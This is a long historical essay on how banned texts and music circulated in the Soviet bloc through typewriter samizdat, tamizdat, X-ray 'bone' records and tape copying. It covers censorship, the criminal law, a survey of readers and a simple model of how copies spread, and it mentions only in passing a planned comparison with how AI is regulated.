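# Samizdat, magnitizdat and tamizdat: how banned texts and songs got past Soviet-bloc controls, and what that shows about controlling AI

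## What the Soviet state controlled and what it left in private hands

Samizdat, Russian for "self-publishing", was the practice of copying texts and passing them from reader to reader without a censor's approval. It developed in the Soviet Union in the 1950s, after Stalin's death, spread to the allied states of Eastern Europe, and lasted until communist rule collapsed there between 1989 and 1991. Readers made many of the copies themselves, on typewriters with carbon paper, and from about 1960 they also copied songs on tape recorders. They used these tools because the state owned the printing presses and record factories. Typewriters were slower and made worse copies, but private citizens could have them at home. Samizdat is a long and fairly well documented case of a government controlling the best tools for an activity while poorer ones stay in private hands. Governments now face a similar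 problem with artificial intelligence, because rules are easier to enforce on the largest models than on the small ones that people run on their own computers.

### Censors, presses and copying machines

The Bolsheviks thought of printing as a weapon. Within days of seizing power in 1917, they signed a Decree on the Press saying that the bourgeois press could be as dangerous as bombs and machine guns (Siddiqi, *The materiality of secrets*, 2023). Four years later Anatoly Lunacharsky, the commissar for education, argued that the state could no more let just anyone print propaganda than let just anyone own a revolver (quoted at length in Golovskoy, *Is There Censorship in the Soviet Union?*, 1985).

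In 1922 the government set up Glavlit, the office that censored printed matter for the rest of the Soviet period. Editors needed its approval before a text went to press. Its officials worked from a list of forbidden subjects, which grew from a few pages in the 1930s to 183 pages in 1987. The list was secret, and according to Siddiqi, people who had never seen it often assumed that it covered more than it did. Sergo Mikoyan, a Politburo member's son who edited the magazine *Latin America*, recalled in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001) that every large publishing house and newspaper had censors, and that censorship extended to beer and vodka labels. Golovskoy put Glavlit's staff at about 70,000, but the figure is little better than a guess, because it rests on unofficial data and Glavlit's structure was a state secret. A sister body, Glavrepertkom, censored theatre, concerts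 and gramophone records, and kept inspectors at the Aprelevka record factory.

State ownership of publishing reinforced censorship. The state banned private publishing houses early on, as Superfin's *The history of Soviet censorship* (1970), itself a samizdat text, describes. When the government let citizens form private cooperatives in the late 1980s, it still barred them from certain trades, including publishing, vodka production, gambling and the sale of medicines (*Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*, reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

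Anyone who wanted to open a printing shop, buy type or acquire a duplicating machine also needed a police permit. The same police system licensed guns, explosives and poisons, so Lunacharsky's comparison was close to literal. According to *Деятельность лицензионно-разрешительных органов в годы Великой Отечественной войны* (2019), a Russian history of police licensing in the Second World War, the police had 3,606 printing works and 8,164 institutions with duplicators on their books at the start of 1942. That year they inspected the printing works 4,681 times and the other institutions 8,459 times, an average of a little over one visit each. Besides political control, the police wanted to stop thieves who were stealing type and forging ration cards, and in 1943 they recruited 230 informers in the shops that printed the cards. Control of duplicators long outlasted rationing. Komaromi (2004),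 in *The Material Existence of Soviet Samizdat*, notes that the state strictly controlled mimeographs (stencil duplicators) and photocopiers until the opening-up of the late 1980s, and that people rarely produced samizdat on a mimeograph.

The photocopier was harder to control because institutes and newspapers needed it for ordinary work. Mikoyan dates the special procedures for these machines to the early 1960s, but Siddiqi writes that the first rudimentary copiers reached workplaces in the late 1970s. The First Department enforced the rules. Every Soviet workplace was supposed to have one of these secrecy offices, which reported to the KGB, the security police. An employee filled out forms to show that a document contained no secrets. Before national holidays, the First Department covered and sealed each copier because officials feared that someone might slip in and copy anti-Soviet material.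 It checked the seals afterwards. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, First Departments kept sealing the copiers and printers but ignored the computers, which used no paper.

People often got around these controls. At Mikoyan's institute, someone bribed the printing staff to copy the philosopher Berdyaev and the poems of the singer Vladimir Vysotsky, and when the director strictly forbade it, the bribes went up. KGB operatives who tested printing offices by walking in without a pass often managed to use the machines. *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, a 1987 article in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a Soviet newspaper that kept six Xerox machines in a locked back office and required signed permission for every job. Staff got into the room after hours to make their own copies. Still, Mikoyan knew of no politically dangerous text that came out of his institute's printing section.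 This is one man's memory of one institute, but it suggests that people would risk using the photocopier to copy Berdyaev but not to copy an attack on the Party.

The controls lasted until the end of the 1980s. On 18 November 1989 the Politburo agreed, in *On Additional Measures in the Informational Sphere* (1989), to proposals that included letting organisations and ordinary citizens use copying machines as long as the material was legal. The head of the KGB was one of the four men who signed the proposals.

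### What stayed in private hands

The wartime list of things that needed a police permit included carrier pigeons, of which 60,008 were registered at the start of 1941, but not typewriters. Offices and shops did have to give the KGB a type sample from each typewriter so that it could trace a text to its source. This was a much weaker measure than locking the machines up, and it did not stop anyone from typing.

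The state could hardly have restricted typing further, because it ran on typed paper. Soviet offices had pools of typists, and from 1948 the rules required a separate, closed pool for secret work. Typists could not leave papers in their desks overnight, and at the end of the day they handed in even spoiled sheets and the backing sheets that protected the roller. In a 1969 case that Siddiqi describes, engineers came back from a Paris trade exhibition and had the open pool type a report of about 350 pages, then learned that a new order made all such reports secret. Their First Department told them to copy it all out by hand so that the closed pool could retype it, and gave way only under pressure from the head of the enterprise. These rules protected documents inside offices, but they did not cover what typists produced in the evening on their own machines at home.

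The Soviet Union also had a very large number of people who could read and type. Literacy was 98.5 per cent in 1959, according to official figures. Mikoyan saw a contradiction in a government that educated its citizens up to university level and then feared what they might do with ideas.

The state also left other household goods in private hands. Families owned cameras for their holidays and radios for the news, and from about 1960 they could buy tape recorders. A camera could photograph the pages of a book, and a tape recorder could copy tapes. To prevent those uses, the state would have had to stop selling popular consumer goods or license them one household at a time.

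### Three words for getting round the censor

The word *samizdat* began as a joke. Soviet publishing houses had compressed names ending in *-izdat*, from the Russian for "publishing house", such as Gosizdat, the state publisher. In the 1940s the Moscow poet Nikolai Glazkov, who could not get his verse into print, typed out copies and put *Samsebyaizdat* on the front page, roughly "Myself-by-Myself Publishers". The name was shortened to *samizdat* and came to cover any text that readers copied and passed on outside the censor's control. *Samizdat Is Russia's Underground Press*, a press article of the period that the CIA kept on file, translated it as "We publish ourselves", with "we" meaning the people and not the state.

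Two more words followed the same pattern. *Magnitizdat*, from *magnitofon*, a tape recorder, meant the same practice with sound, where one person played a tape and another recorded it. *Tamizdat*, from *tam*, "there", meant works printed abroad, often from a smuggled manuscript, and then brought back in by travellers and diplomats. The three overlapped a good deal. A novel might start as a typescript (the typed original and its carbon copies), go abroad and come back as a printed book, which a reader might then photograph or retype.

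### What the criminal law punished

Locks and permits controlled tools by restricting who could use them. The state relied on criminal law, mainly two articles of the Russian republic's code, to deal with people who used the equipment left in private hands. The other Soviet republics had close equivalents to these articles.

Article 70 of the 1960 criminal code outlawed "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda". The English text in *Article 70*, a page on the website that archives the best-known samizdat bulletin, A Chronicle of Current Events, covers agitation, spreading slander against the Soviet system, and the "circulation or preparation or keeping" of literature with such content. A first offender faced six months to seven years in a camp, plus up to five years of exile, meaning forced residence in a remote place. Someone previously convicted of an especially serious state crime faced three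 to ten years. The KGB investigated these cases, and the code classed them with espionage and treason. The prosecutor had to prove that the accused meant to subvert or weaken the Soviet regime or to commit some other grave crime against the state.

Article 190-1, added in 1966, dropped that requirement. The text on the same site, titled *Dissemination of Fabrications Known to Be False*, covers anyone who made or spread written works containing deliberate falsehoods that defamed the Soviet system. A court could impose up to three years in an ordinary camp, up to a year of corrective labour, or a fine of up to 100 rubles. The ordinary police handled the investigation. The prosecutor had to show that the statements were false and that the accused knew it, which on paper is hard to prove against a typist copying somebody else's essay.

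Typing or owning a typescript was therefore not an offence in itself. Whether it was a crime depended on the content and the person's state of mind. Article 70 covered possession, but only for a subversive purpose. Article 190-1 did not cover possession, but it did cover manufacture, so a typist could break it without showing the pages to anyone.

Neither of the articles under which people were sent to the camps set a limit on the number of copies a citizen could type. Under both, a single copy could be enough for a conviction, and typing a hundred copies of a harmless poem was no crime. Popular accounts sometimes say that citizens could legally type up to a fixed number of copies, though they disagree about the number. That claim may come from some lesser regulation, or from the number of carbon copies a typewriter could make at once.

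Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Anti-Soviet Agitation and Propaganda* states that the vast majority of political prisoners between 1956 and 1986 were convicted of that offence, so the need to prove purpose cannot have been much of an obstacle. Prosecutors could also avoid both articles by bringing a different charge. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky, whose verse circulated in typescript, for "social parasitism", which in effect meant having no regular job.

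### The tools and their substitutes

The typewriter, the camera and the tape recorder were low-grade substitutes for controlled tools, doing some of the same work but more slowly or less well. In 1979 Glavlit ordered libraries and bookshops to withdraw six books by A. L. L'vov, a writer who had emigrated. The order, which Golovskoy reproduces, lists print runs of between 15,000 and 65,000 copies each. By contrast, a samizdat typist using carbon paper and thin onionskin made several copies at a time, as Ann Komaromi explained in an interview with Alfaro, and often had to use cheap paper that did not last. One set of photographic negatives could in theory yield any number of prints, but making them took a camera and a supply of photographic paper, and the result was bulky.

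The weak point of copied sound recordings was that each generation of copying added noise. Before tape recorders were common, people also cut bone records, gramophone discs made by hand from used X-ray film.

| Controlled tool | Substitute | What the substitute lost |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Typewriter and carbon paper | Speed and quality: several copies per typing, the lower ones faint, and a full retyping for each new batch |
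| Duplicator or photocopier | Camera and photographic paper | Speed and convenience: every page needed developing and printing, and a book became a thick stack |
| Record factory | Bone records, later tape recorders | Quality and speed: short, noisy discs; tapes that took hours to copy and got worse with each generation |
| Soviet publishing house | Publisher abroad | Reach: properly printed books, but only as many as people could get across the border |
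| Soviet radio station | Home radio tuned to a foreign station | Reliability: the state jammed broadcasts, and listeners had no copy unless they taped one or wrote it down |

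## Typewriters, carbon paper and retyping, 1956 to the 1970s

Before Soviet readers typed banned poems, they learned them by heart or copied them out by hand. The best-known case is *Requiem*, Anna Akhmatova's cycle about the women who waited outside a Leningrad prison for news of arrested relatives. Akhmatova wrote most of it between 1938 and 1940, while her own son was a prisoner. According to *Rekviem* (2021), an entry in *Voci libere in URSS*, an Italian reference work on Soviet dissent, the poem survived only in memory until at least 1962.

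Literary Hub's *Writing Poetry Under Stalin* (2017), an extract from a book by the literary scholar Martin Puchner, describes how Akhmatova preserved a poem through memory. She wrote each section on paper, memorised it and burned the sheet. She then read the poem repeatedly to her closest friends, no more than a dozen women, until they knew it too. She did not want them to change a single word. The police could search her flat and find nothing, but the poem could reach only people she trusted enough to recite it to, and nobody could have kept a novel this way.

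Other people wrote texts out by hand. Albert Parry, the Slavic scholar who wrote *Samizdat Is Russia's Underground Press*, saw a handwritten, solidly bound religious book, made in Moscow in 1925, in a Frankfurt collection. Handwriting took at least as long as typing and produced only one copy.

The typewriter took over after Stalin's death, when a page of verse was less likely to get its owner killed. Puchner writes that typed samizdat began with poems by Akhmatova and a few others, partly because poems are short. The literary historian Yasha Klots writes in *Akhmatova's Requiem Abroad, 60 Years Later* (Research Centre for East European Studies) that Akhmatova put *Requiem* on paper in 1962 and the magazine *Novyi Mir* refused to print it. He says "thousands of stray copies" then circulated in samizdat, though nobody was able to count them.

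Readers also began to type magazines. Komaromi and Kuzovkin's catalogue of samizdat periodicals, *Каталог периодики самиздата* (2018), starts in 1956. Alexander Ginzburg, a young Muscovite, compiled the most famous early title, *Sintaksis* ("Syntax"), in 1959 and 1960. He brought out three issues, with ten poets in each and five poems per poet, before the police arrested him. Parry lists three more underground journals that appeared in 1965 and were still mostly devoted to poetry. After a court sent two writers to the camps in 1966, typists spent more of their time on political texts.

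### Making the copies

To make several copies at once, a typist stacked sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and rolled the stack into the machine. Each key struck the top sheet through an inked ribbon, and the force of the blow pressed carbon onto the sheets underneath. The force weakened with every layer, so the lower copies came out faint. Thick paper absorbed the force after a few sheets. Onionskin, a thin paper, let it reach more sheets and was easier to hide, but typists could not always get it.

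The most quoted figure is four copies per typing. Komaromi traces it to Alexander Galich's song "We Are No Worse than Horace", in which the Erika, an East German typewriter, "takes four copies", and that is enough. Other accounts give higher figures, with Parry reporting four to eight carbon copies per page, The Moscow Times five to ten copies, and Puchner around ten. These figures don't necessarily conflict. Some writers may have counted the top sheet and others only the carbons, paper varied in thickness, and people differed over how faint a copy they would accept.

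*The dispersed author. The problem of literary authority in samizdat textual production* (Parisi, 2015) quotes the Leningrad writer Mikhail Kheifets's recollections of having samizdat copied. Kheifets borrowed texts from a friend and took them to a typist he trusted, who made five copies. He then assembled each booklet from sheets of different carbon layers so that all five were equally legible. He sold four to friends for a fifth of the cost each and kept one as his reward for organising the job. The friend who lent him the texts thought Kheifets was only a reader.

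A contributor to The Moscow Times described what such copies looked like. In the early 1980s the émigré novelist Vasily Aksyonov lent the contributor, then a student, three typed volumes by the Leningrad poet Yevgeny Rein. One was clearly a top copy, with crisp letters and neat corrections. Another seemed to combine sheets from different layers. Its first page was quite clear, but by page nine some letters faded into white and others ran together in black clumps. Corrections were the hardest part of a carbon copy to read, because the typist had struck one letter on top of another and the blur hid both. All the texts were still readable.

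Readers often had to pass a text on after one night, so they read until morning, alone or aloud to friends. Typists left long works unbound and often split them into chapters so that several people could read at once. A man born in 1941 remembered sitting in a circle in about 1970 and passing along the pages of Solzhenitsyn's novel *Cancer Ward*. Another reader typed out Venedikt Erofeev's *Moscow Circles* with their mother in about 1972. An acquaintance later borrowed the book and spent several hours one night dictating it over the telephone to a girlfriend who was a professional typist.

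When a book was too long to type before it had to go back, some readers photographed it. One reader who had an 800-page book for a single day photographed every page, returned the book and made the prints later. Viacheslav Igrunov's underground lending library in Odessa had about 500 books and depended on photographic copying. Readers often called such prints "photocopies", so people who remember a photocopied book may mean photographic prints, not copies made by someone who got past the seals on an office copier.

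### Who copied, and who paid

These memories come from the first attempt to survey ordinary samizdat readers. Surviving typescripts rarely show who typed them, passed them on or read them, and according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Samizdat Survey*, only the personal stories of those involved can fill the gap. But most published memoirs are by well-known dissidents. The literary scholar Josephine von Zitzewitz and Gennady Kuzovkin, a historian at the Memorial Society in Moscow, therefore put 63 questions online on 14 March 2017 and advertised the survey on social media and Russian news sites. Kuzovkin's article about the project, *Первая онлайн-анкета о Самиздате* (2017), reports 50 replies in the first three days and 100 by early August. By 26 June 2018 the total had reached 122.

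The respondents volunteered and are not a cross-section of Soviet readers. Of the 122, 105 had a university or postgraduate degree, and 82 were born in Moscow or Leningrad. The form took an hour or more to fill in, which probably put off people who had seen a single typescript and thought little more about it. Only 20 respondents were born before 1950, so the survey is a much better guide to the 1970s and 1980s than to the years of *Sintaksis*. Von Zitzewitz herself treats the numbers as only an indication.

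The clearest finding is that readers were also the copyists. Seventy-one respondents had reproduced texts, usually on a typewriter. Another 34 had passed texts on or retold them, and only 12 had just read them. This kind of sample surely overstates the share of copyists, perhaps by a lot. But even if the true share was a fraction of that, reading and publishing overlapped far more than they do with printed books.

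Von Zitzewitz also asked the copyists for their reasons. Thirty-two of the 71 said that they admired the text, wanted friends to read it or wanted to own it. Another 17 copied because somebody asked them to, they had taken on a job for a magazine, or they could type fast. Only four gave a plainly moral or political reason. A former pupil at a Moscow training centre said that in 1983 the typing teacher split up a banned manual of folk medicine and handed it out to the class as speed practice.

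Readers got the texts mostly from friends, relatives and fellow students. University halls of residence, where students shared rooms, were good places to find them. One respondent said he read samizdat regularly from 1972 on because of a single friendship. Others never became regular readers because they didn't know the right person, or knew people who passed on novels but nobody who had political texts. Most of those who had a contact knew many other readers. Seventy-three respondents knew more than ten, and 28 of those respondents knew more than a hundred. Another 27 said "many" or that most of their acquaintances read samizdat. One pointed out that nobody would have tried to count at the time, because people would have suspected anyone who asked of being an informer.

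Money played a smaller but growing part. Twenty-five respondents had bought or sold samizdat, and 48 knew of texts sold or made for sale. Komaromi told Alfaro that "typist" usually meant someone, most often a woman, whom an author or editor had asked to make exact copies, sometimes for pay. One respondent who typed for money in the last years of samizdat charged the going rate per page, with extra for footnotes and for foreign words added by hand. The poet Eduard Limonov sold typed volumes of his own verse for five rubles each, which offended people who thought samizdat should be free.

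Some typists would take money only for certain texts. Ludmila Alekseeva, later a historian of the dissident movement, charged her husband's friends for copying books but would never have taken money for typing *A Chronicle of Current Events* (Parisi 2015, in *Samizdat. Between Practices and Representations*). The Leningrad editor Leonid Zhmud gave Nabokov and Platonov to typists, who loved their work, and had Solzhenitsyn photocopied. So even when a reader paid for the typing, what got typed depended partly on what the typist was willing to spend a week on.

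### Whether a text could keep itself going

No one ran this system as a whole, and no one decided how many copies of a text there should be. A typed text survived if enough of its readers went on to type it again. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much that depended on small differences:

new typings per typing = copies made × readers per copy × share of readers who retype

Suppose a typist makes 5 copies, 4 people read each copy, and 1 reader in 20 types the text again. Each typing then leads on average to 5 × 4 × 1/20 = 1 more, which is just enough to keep the text circulating. The text spreads if this result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the total number of readers after the first typing and five further rounds of retyping, assuming that nobody reads the text twice.

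| Copies per typing | Readers per copy | Share who retype | New typings per typing | Readers after five rounds of retyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 in 20 | 0.8 | about 60 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 in 20 | 1.6 | about 840 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 2,520 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 | about 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 2.5 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 in 40 | 0.5 | about 40 |
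| 5 | 4 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 1,260 |

With Galich's four copies and the other numbers unchanged, the text stops spreading after reaching about 80 people. With ten copies, its readership doubles each round. So the quality of the carbon paper could matter a good deal, but so could a reader's willingness to lend a text to ten people instead of two. Because the numbers multiply, an increase in one can make up for a shortfall in another. It also means that the authorities could stop a text from spreading without restricting typewriters. If fear halved both the number of readers per copy and the share who retyped, a readership that had been doubling each round would instead halve each round until the text died out.

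A text could still die out if each typing led to an average of one more. If each of 20 readers has a 1 in 20 chance of retyping it, there is about a 36 per cent chance that none of them will. A text that started from a single typing would eventually stop being retyped. It would have a better chance of lasting if the author's friends typed several batches at the start. The model also ignores the overlap between friends' circles. After a few rounds, many copies would have gone to people who had already read the text or who put them on a shelf. In the survey, 102 respondents had kept some samizdat at home, although one thought that this was wrong and that texts "needed to be disseminated".

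The survey cannot be used to work out the missing share, because it asked only whether respondents had *ever* reproduced samizdat. Someone who read forty texts and typed out two of them would have answered yes, despite retyping only 1 text in 20. Of the respondents, 58 per cent said yes, and putting that figure into the formula would give more than eleven new typings for every typing. The true share must also have varied widely between texts, since people mostly copied what they admired.

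Plenty of samizdat probably never came near 1. An Other Voices article on an exhibition of mainly Moscow samizdat from the late 1950s to the early 1990s gives a typical circulation of 5 to 10 copies for the journals on show, which is one or two typings. Editors who typed each issue for a circle of friends did not need strangers to retype it, so a small circulation did not mean they had failed.

Length was the other great obstacle. Reliable records of typing speeds in samizdat are lacking, so the hours here also rest on assumptions. If a typed page holds 300 words and a practised typist types 40 words a minute, the typist produces eight pages an hour. A ten-page poem then takes an hour and a quarter, and the fifty poems in an issue of *Sintaksis*, at a page each, take a little over six hours. A novel of 400 typed pages takes 50 hours, or 100 for an amateur who types half as fast. The practised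 typist could type 64 pages in an eight-hour night, about a sixth of the novel. This helps to explain why poetry came first, and why people who had a long book for only one night photographed it.

At five copies per typing, each copy of the novel takes ten hours of work. Matching a print run of 15,000, the smallest print run of the six books that Glavlit withdrew in 1979, would take 3,000 typings and 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. A printing works could do the same job in days. But divided among 3,000 readers, the work comes to 50 hours each, or two or three weeks of evenings, and nobody had to raise money, rent a building or organise the others. If the number of typings doubled in each round, the first typing and eleven rounds of retyping would produce more than enough copies.

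Some activists still thought typing was a poor way to publish. In 1971 Alexander Bolonkin, who edited a samizdat political journal, proposed replacing it with *kolizdat*, "collective publishing", in which a network would secretly print thick journals and sell them to subscribers. According to Parisi, surveillance and repression kept anything like this from developing in the Soviet Union. A press would have saved thousands of hours of typing, but it was a single large object that the police could find.

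### What copying did to the texts

A faint fifth carbon was unpleasant to read but usually held the whole work. A reader who could tell that a grey smear was an *a* and not an *o* lost nothing, and could normally work out a missing letter from the rest of the word or sentence. When that reader retyped the page, the new top sheet was as sharp as the first one, so faintness did not build up over successive rounds of copying the way noise did on tape.

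Mistakes built up with each retyping. If every typist left one uncorrected error per page, a 400-page novel would pick up 400 errors in each generation and 2,000 after five. That is still under 2 per cent of its words, and careful readers would have corrected many of them. This hardly mattered to someone who wanted the story or the argument, but a poem could tolerate far fewer errors.

In 1963 the émigré scholar Gleb Struve published the first printed edition of Akhmatova's *Requiem* in Munich, using an authorised typescript. A year later the émigré magazine *Grani* printed a different text from a stray samizdat copy. Struve complained to its editor, Natalia Tarasova, that most of the differences were "errors or personal inventions of the scribe". Tarasova replied that she had chosen to print the poem as it had arrived from Russia, and that history would judge Struve's edition the classic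 one and hers "half-folklore", as Klots relates in the essay for the Research Centre for East European Studies. Both had a point, since Tarasova's version was not the poem as Akhmatova wrote it but was one that people in Russia were actually reading.

Different versions circulated for years. One survey respondent, born in 1949, had typed out *Requiem* and remembered manuscript versions that did not always match the final printed text. The dozen friends Akhmatova had drilled aloud in the 1930s may well have known the poem more accurately than many people who had a copy. People also tried to control the wording. After Akhmatova's death in 1966, 25 numbered typescripts of the poem circulated secretly in Moscow, according to Voci libere in URSS.

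Typists and translators also cut texts on purpose, to save time or to suit their readers. Leon Uris's long novel *Exodus*, about the founding of Israel, was one of the most popular works in Jewish samizdat, according to the Wende Museum's *Samizdat*. Several Russian translations circulated, some a fraction of the original's length. Komaromi had the impression that Jewish readers responded strongly to the story and were glad to have it in any form. By the arithmetic above, a version a quarter as long would take a quarter of the time to type, so the short *Exodus* may have spread further than a complete one could have. Natalia Trauberg, who translated C. S. Lewis and G. K. Chesterton for samizdat, left out long passages that she thought her readers didn't know enough theology to follow.

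Other losses were accidental. Typists could not easily type footnotes and had to add them by hand. In an archive copy of the first issue of *37*, a Leningrad magazine of the 1970s, an article has its reference marks but no notes. When von Zitzewitz asked about this, the editor said she must never have seen that copy, or she would have written the notes in. Two archives hold copies of issue 12 of another Leningrad magazine, *Chasy* ("The Clock"). One copy contains a report on a religious-philosophical seminar. The other omits it from both the text and the table of contents, so its readers had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

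Readers could repair texts as well as damage them. In 1966 and 1967 a Moscow magazine printed a censored version of Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*. Samizdat readers passed round the passages the censor had cut, restored them to their own copies and corrected mistakes. This gave them a more complete version, on cheap typing paper, than the printed one. Readers took this trouble far more often with Russian literature than with translated bestsellers.

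The same care could introduce errors into a correct text. Varlam Shalamov, who wrote stories about the Kolyma labour camps, deliberately ended one sentence in the middle of a word, with *rabo...*, the start of *rabotali*, "we worked". Copyists assumed that an earlier typist had dropped the last letters, and added them. Parisi suspects that the same readers would have accepted the unfinished word in a printed book and tried to work out what Shalamov meant by it.

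## Banned music on X-ray film and tape, 1946 to 1980

Readers could type out a banned poem, but before about 1960 few Soviet homes contained anything that could copy a gramophone record. Copying one meant cutting a new groove into a blank disc with a special machine, and the state controlled the supply of discs much as it controlled printing. Music lovers first used X-ray film instead and then, far more successfully, tape.

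Bootleggers had plenty to copy because the censors objected to so much. Garage Museum's *X-ray Records 1946–1964* lists Western jazz and rock and roll, music by Russian émigrés, prison songs, the mambo, and the songs of Vadim Kozin, a Soviet star whose work the authorities banned after imprisoning him on charges of homosexuality. Sailors and diplomats smuggled in foreign records, but one could cost a month's wages, according to the X-Ray Audio Project, which collects bone records and the memories of people who made them.

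### Cutting records on X-ray film

The trade began in Leningrad in 1946. According to Voci libere in URSS, a sound engineer called Stanislav Filonov opened a recording studio there that year with a German Telefunken machine. It was a recording lathe, whose needle cuts a groove instead of following one as a gramophone's does. In Michigan Public's *Bones And Grooves* (2016), Stephen Coates, the British musician who founded the X-Ray Audio Project, says that customers at a Leningrad shop, probably Filonov's, watched the machine at work and then built their own. *Inside the Covert World of Bootleg X-Ray Records* (Daly, 2017) describes how two eighteen-year-olds, Ruslan Bogoslovsky and Boris Taigin, made theirs out of old gramophones and parts from tools such as drills.

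Amateurs could even find instructions for making X-ray recordings in the official press. The X-Ray Audio Project's *1940s X-Ray Tutorial* reproduces an article from the Soviet magazine *Radiofront* on how to fit a cutting attachment to a gramophone and record onto a used X-ray plate. Such articles usually said the purpose was to preserve speeches by Stalin and other leaders.

X-ray film was soft enough to cut and strong enough to hold a groove. *X-ray decks* (Volpicelli, 2017) explains that it was also easy to get, because it was flammable and hospitals had to dispose of it within a year. The bootlegger drew round a plate, cut out a rough disc by hand and made a hole in the middle. The original record then played on one turntable while a lathe beside it cut the sound into the film at 78 revolutions a minute. Each copy therefore required playing the song again. A disc was usually recorded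 on one side, which held about three minutes of music.

Some people made the discs as a hobby. Nikolai Dushenko, a factory machinist in eastern Ukraine, built a lathe in 1961 with two motors and a threaded arm for the cutting head. His son still has it. Dushenko used acid to wash the images of bones off the film. Schoolchildren ordered recorded greetings from him for their teachers.

If changing the film and restarting the record took two minutes, one lathe could make twelve discs an hour, or nearly a hundred in a night. That was faster than typing a novel, but the discs were harder for buyers to copy. A reader who borrowed a typescript could retype it, whereas someone who bought a bone record needed a lathe to copy it, and the copy would have sounded even worse. The few people who had lathes therefore made nearly all the records, and the police could reduce the supply by arresting them.

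### Sellers, buyers and the 1958 ban

Even people who loved bone records admitted that most sounded bad. Some of the bootleggers told Coates that the discs "sounded like sand". Nikolai Kurganov, who had made about fifty discs with a cousin, once played Coates a bone record on a wind-up gramophone. Coates recalled in The Moscow Times' *British Musician Tells Story of Russian Records on Bones* that he could just hear "a little tune in the middle of the noise", while Kurganov sat smiling. Bogoslovsky's discs sounded much better, but bone records in general wore out quickly. Most English-language accounts of the trade rely on Coates's interviews, in which people recalled events from fifty years earlier, so the prices and dates may be wrong.

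Sellers stood outside the GUM department store in Moscow with the discs up their sleeves. The film was so flexible that 25 discs fitted into each sleeve, according to Siefert's *Underground Music Reproduction and Distribution in the US and USSR*. Siefert adds that most of the songs were tangos and popular tunes, with a couple of jazz standards and a few Elvis Presley ballads. A disc cost a few rubles, and buyers didn't know what was on it until they got home. If someone asked for "Rock Around the Clock" and the seller didn't have it, the seller might go round the corner, write that title on another disc and bring it back. Some buyers had never heard Bill Haley and were satisfied with the substitute. There were also stories of discs that played a few bars of forbidden music, then a voice mocking the listener, and X-Ray Audio Project's *Skeleton Satire* raises the possibility that officials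 made them.

Sellers could hardly go to the police if they were robbed. When Kurganov and his cousin first tried to sell their fifty records, a man who seemed to be a customer led them into a courtyard, pulled out a knife and demanded all of them. Kurganov told Coates that he had done nothing illegal since.

In 1958 the government made bone records illegal and linked them to "hooliganism", a vague offence that covered many kinds of bad behaviour. Siefert suggests that the ban was partly a reaction to the international youth festival of 1957, when visitors played popular music of every kind in Moscow. But police were arresting bootleggers before the ban, and X-Ray Audio Project's *Blatnaya, Blood and Bone Music* includes a photograph of some under arrest in Leningrad in 1957. It also describes a newsreel in which the police question young people who had sold foxtrots on X-rays, while the narrator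 promises to shame such "dirty shadows". Coates dates the newsreel to 1957, but Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Shadows on the Sidewalks (1960)* dates it to 1960, so it may have been made before or after the ban.

Bogoslovsky served three prison sentences for bootlegging in the 1950s and early 1960s, according to X-Ray Audio Project's *Ruslan Bogaslovsky's Criminal Record*. Rudolph Fuchs, who had given blood many times to pay for a cutting machine, served two years. The police had asked him to inform, and he agreed but gave them false information. These prison terms must have frightened some people out of the business, but others carried on, and Dushenko built his lathe three years after the ban.

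### Why tape took over

Bone records probably faded in 1963 and 1964 because by then enough people could afford a tape recorder. Volpicelli writes that the Party made the X-ray trade obsolete within months by allowing citizens to own recorders in 1964, but recorders were legal earlier than that. Vladimir Kovner, a Leningrad engineer who became a major collector of banned songs, bought one on his first payday in mid-1959.

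The Soviet state made the tape recorders itself. Its factories produced 128,000 open-reel machines in 1960, nearly half a million in 1965 and over a million a year by 1970, according to Gerald Stanton Smith's *Songs to Seven Strings* (1984). If output rose steadily between those dates, they made nearly six million from 1960 to 1970. Smith, who first saw one in 1963, found the machines very crude. Something was always out of order, the speed varied and the tape was dreadful. Cassettes might have made copying easier still, but they were rare and very expensive even in 1984. Melodiya, the state record company, feared that people would buy classical cassettes and record over them.

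To copy a tape, two friends connected their recorders with a cable and pressed the buttons. An hour of songs took an hour to copy, but nobody had to work during that hour or know how to type. In an interview in Sargent's *Refrains of Dissent*, Kovner said that a typist could give away four copies, which fell apart after ten or twelve readings, and "very rarely would someone else retype it". With tape, he said, "it was a chain reaction". Far more people will press a button than type for fifty hours, though Kovner may have underestimated how many readers made copies, since more than half of those in von Zitzewitz's survey had copied texts.

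Siefert puts the number of bone records in the tens of thousands and the number of magnitizdat tapes in the millions. Both figures are impressions. The tape figure comes from the poet Yevgeny Yevtushenko in 1988, and Smith thinks nobody will ever be able to count the tapes. The bone figure looks low. At twelve discs an hour, one person could have cut 50,000 in about two years of full-time work, and most big cities had bootleggers for nearly two decades. The tape figure is easy to believe because it requires only one copied tape for every two or three recorders. A reel also held far more than the single song on a disc, so tape carried much more music even if people made several times as many bone records as Siefert estimates.

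Most of that music was not by Soviet dissidents. Smith found that tape collectors mostly had Western pop and rock, copied from foreign broadcasts or smuggled records, and that underground Russian songs were a minority taste among them. In the Ukrainian city of Dnepropetrovsk, people could pay a recording salon to put a favourite song on a disc as a greeting. By 1970, according to research Siefert cites, 90 per cent of the requests there were for the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Fuchs, who had gone to prison for selling bone records, later rented out his record collection by the hour for people to tape at home.

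### What copying did to the sound

Most of the Russian songs that spread on tape were by the bards, poets who sang their own verses to a guitar, often in private flats. Kovner remembered the first major recording of the bard Bulat Okudzhava, made in 1961 in a communal apartment, with twenty friends present and a couple of tape recorders on a small table beside the vodka. Each recorder made a separate master tape, which people then copied. Later, when Vladimir Vysotsky sang in small towns, audience members brought their own recorders. An online database lists 245 live recordings of one Vysotsky song, "I Don't Love".

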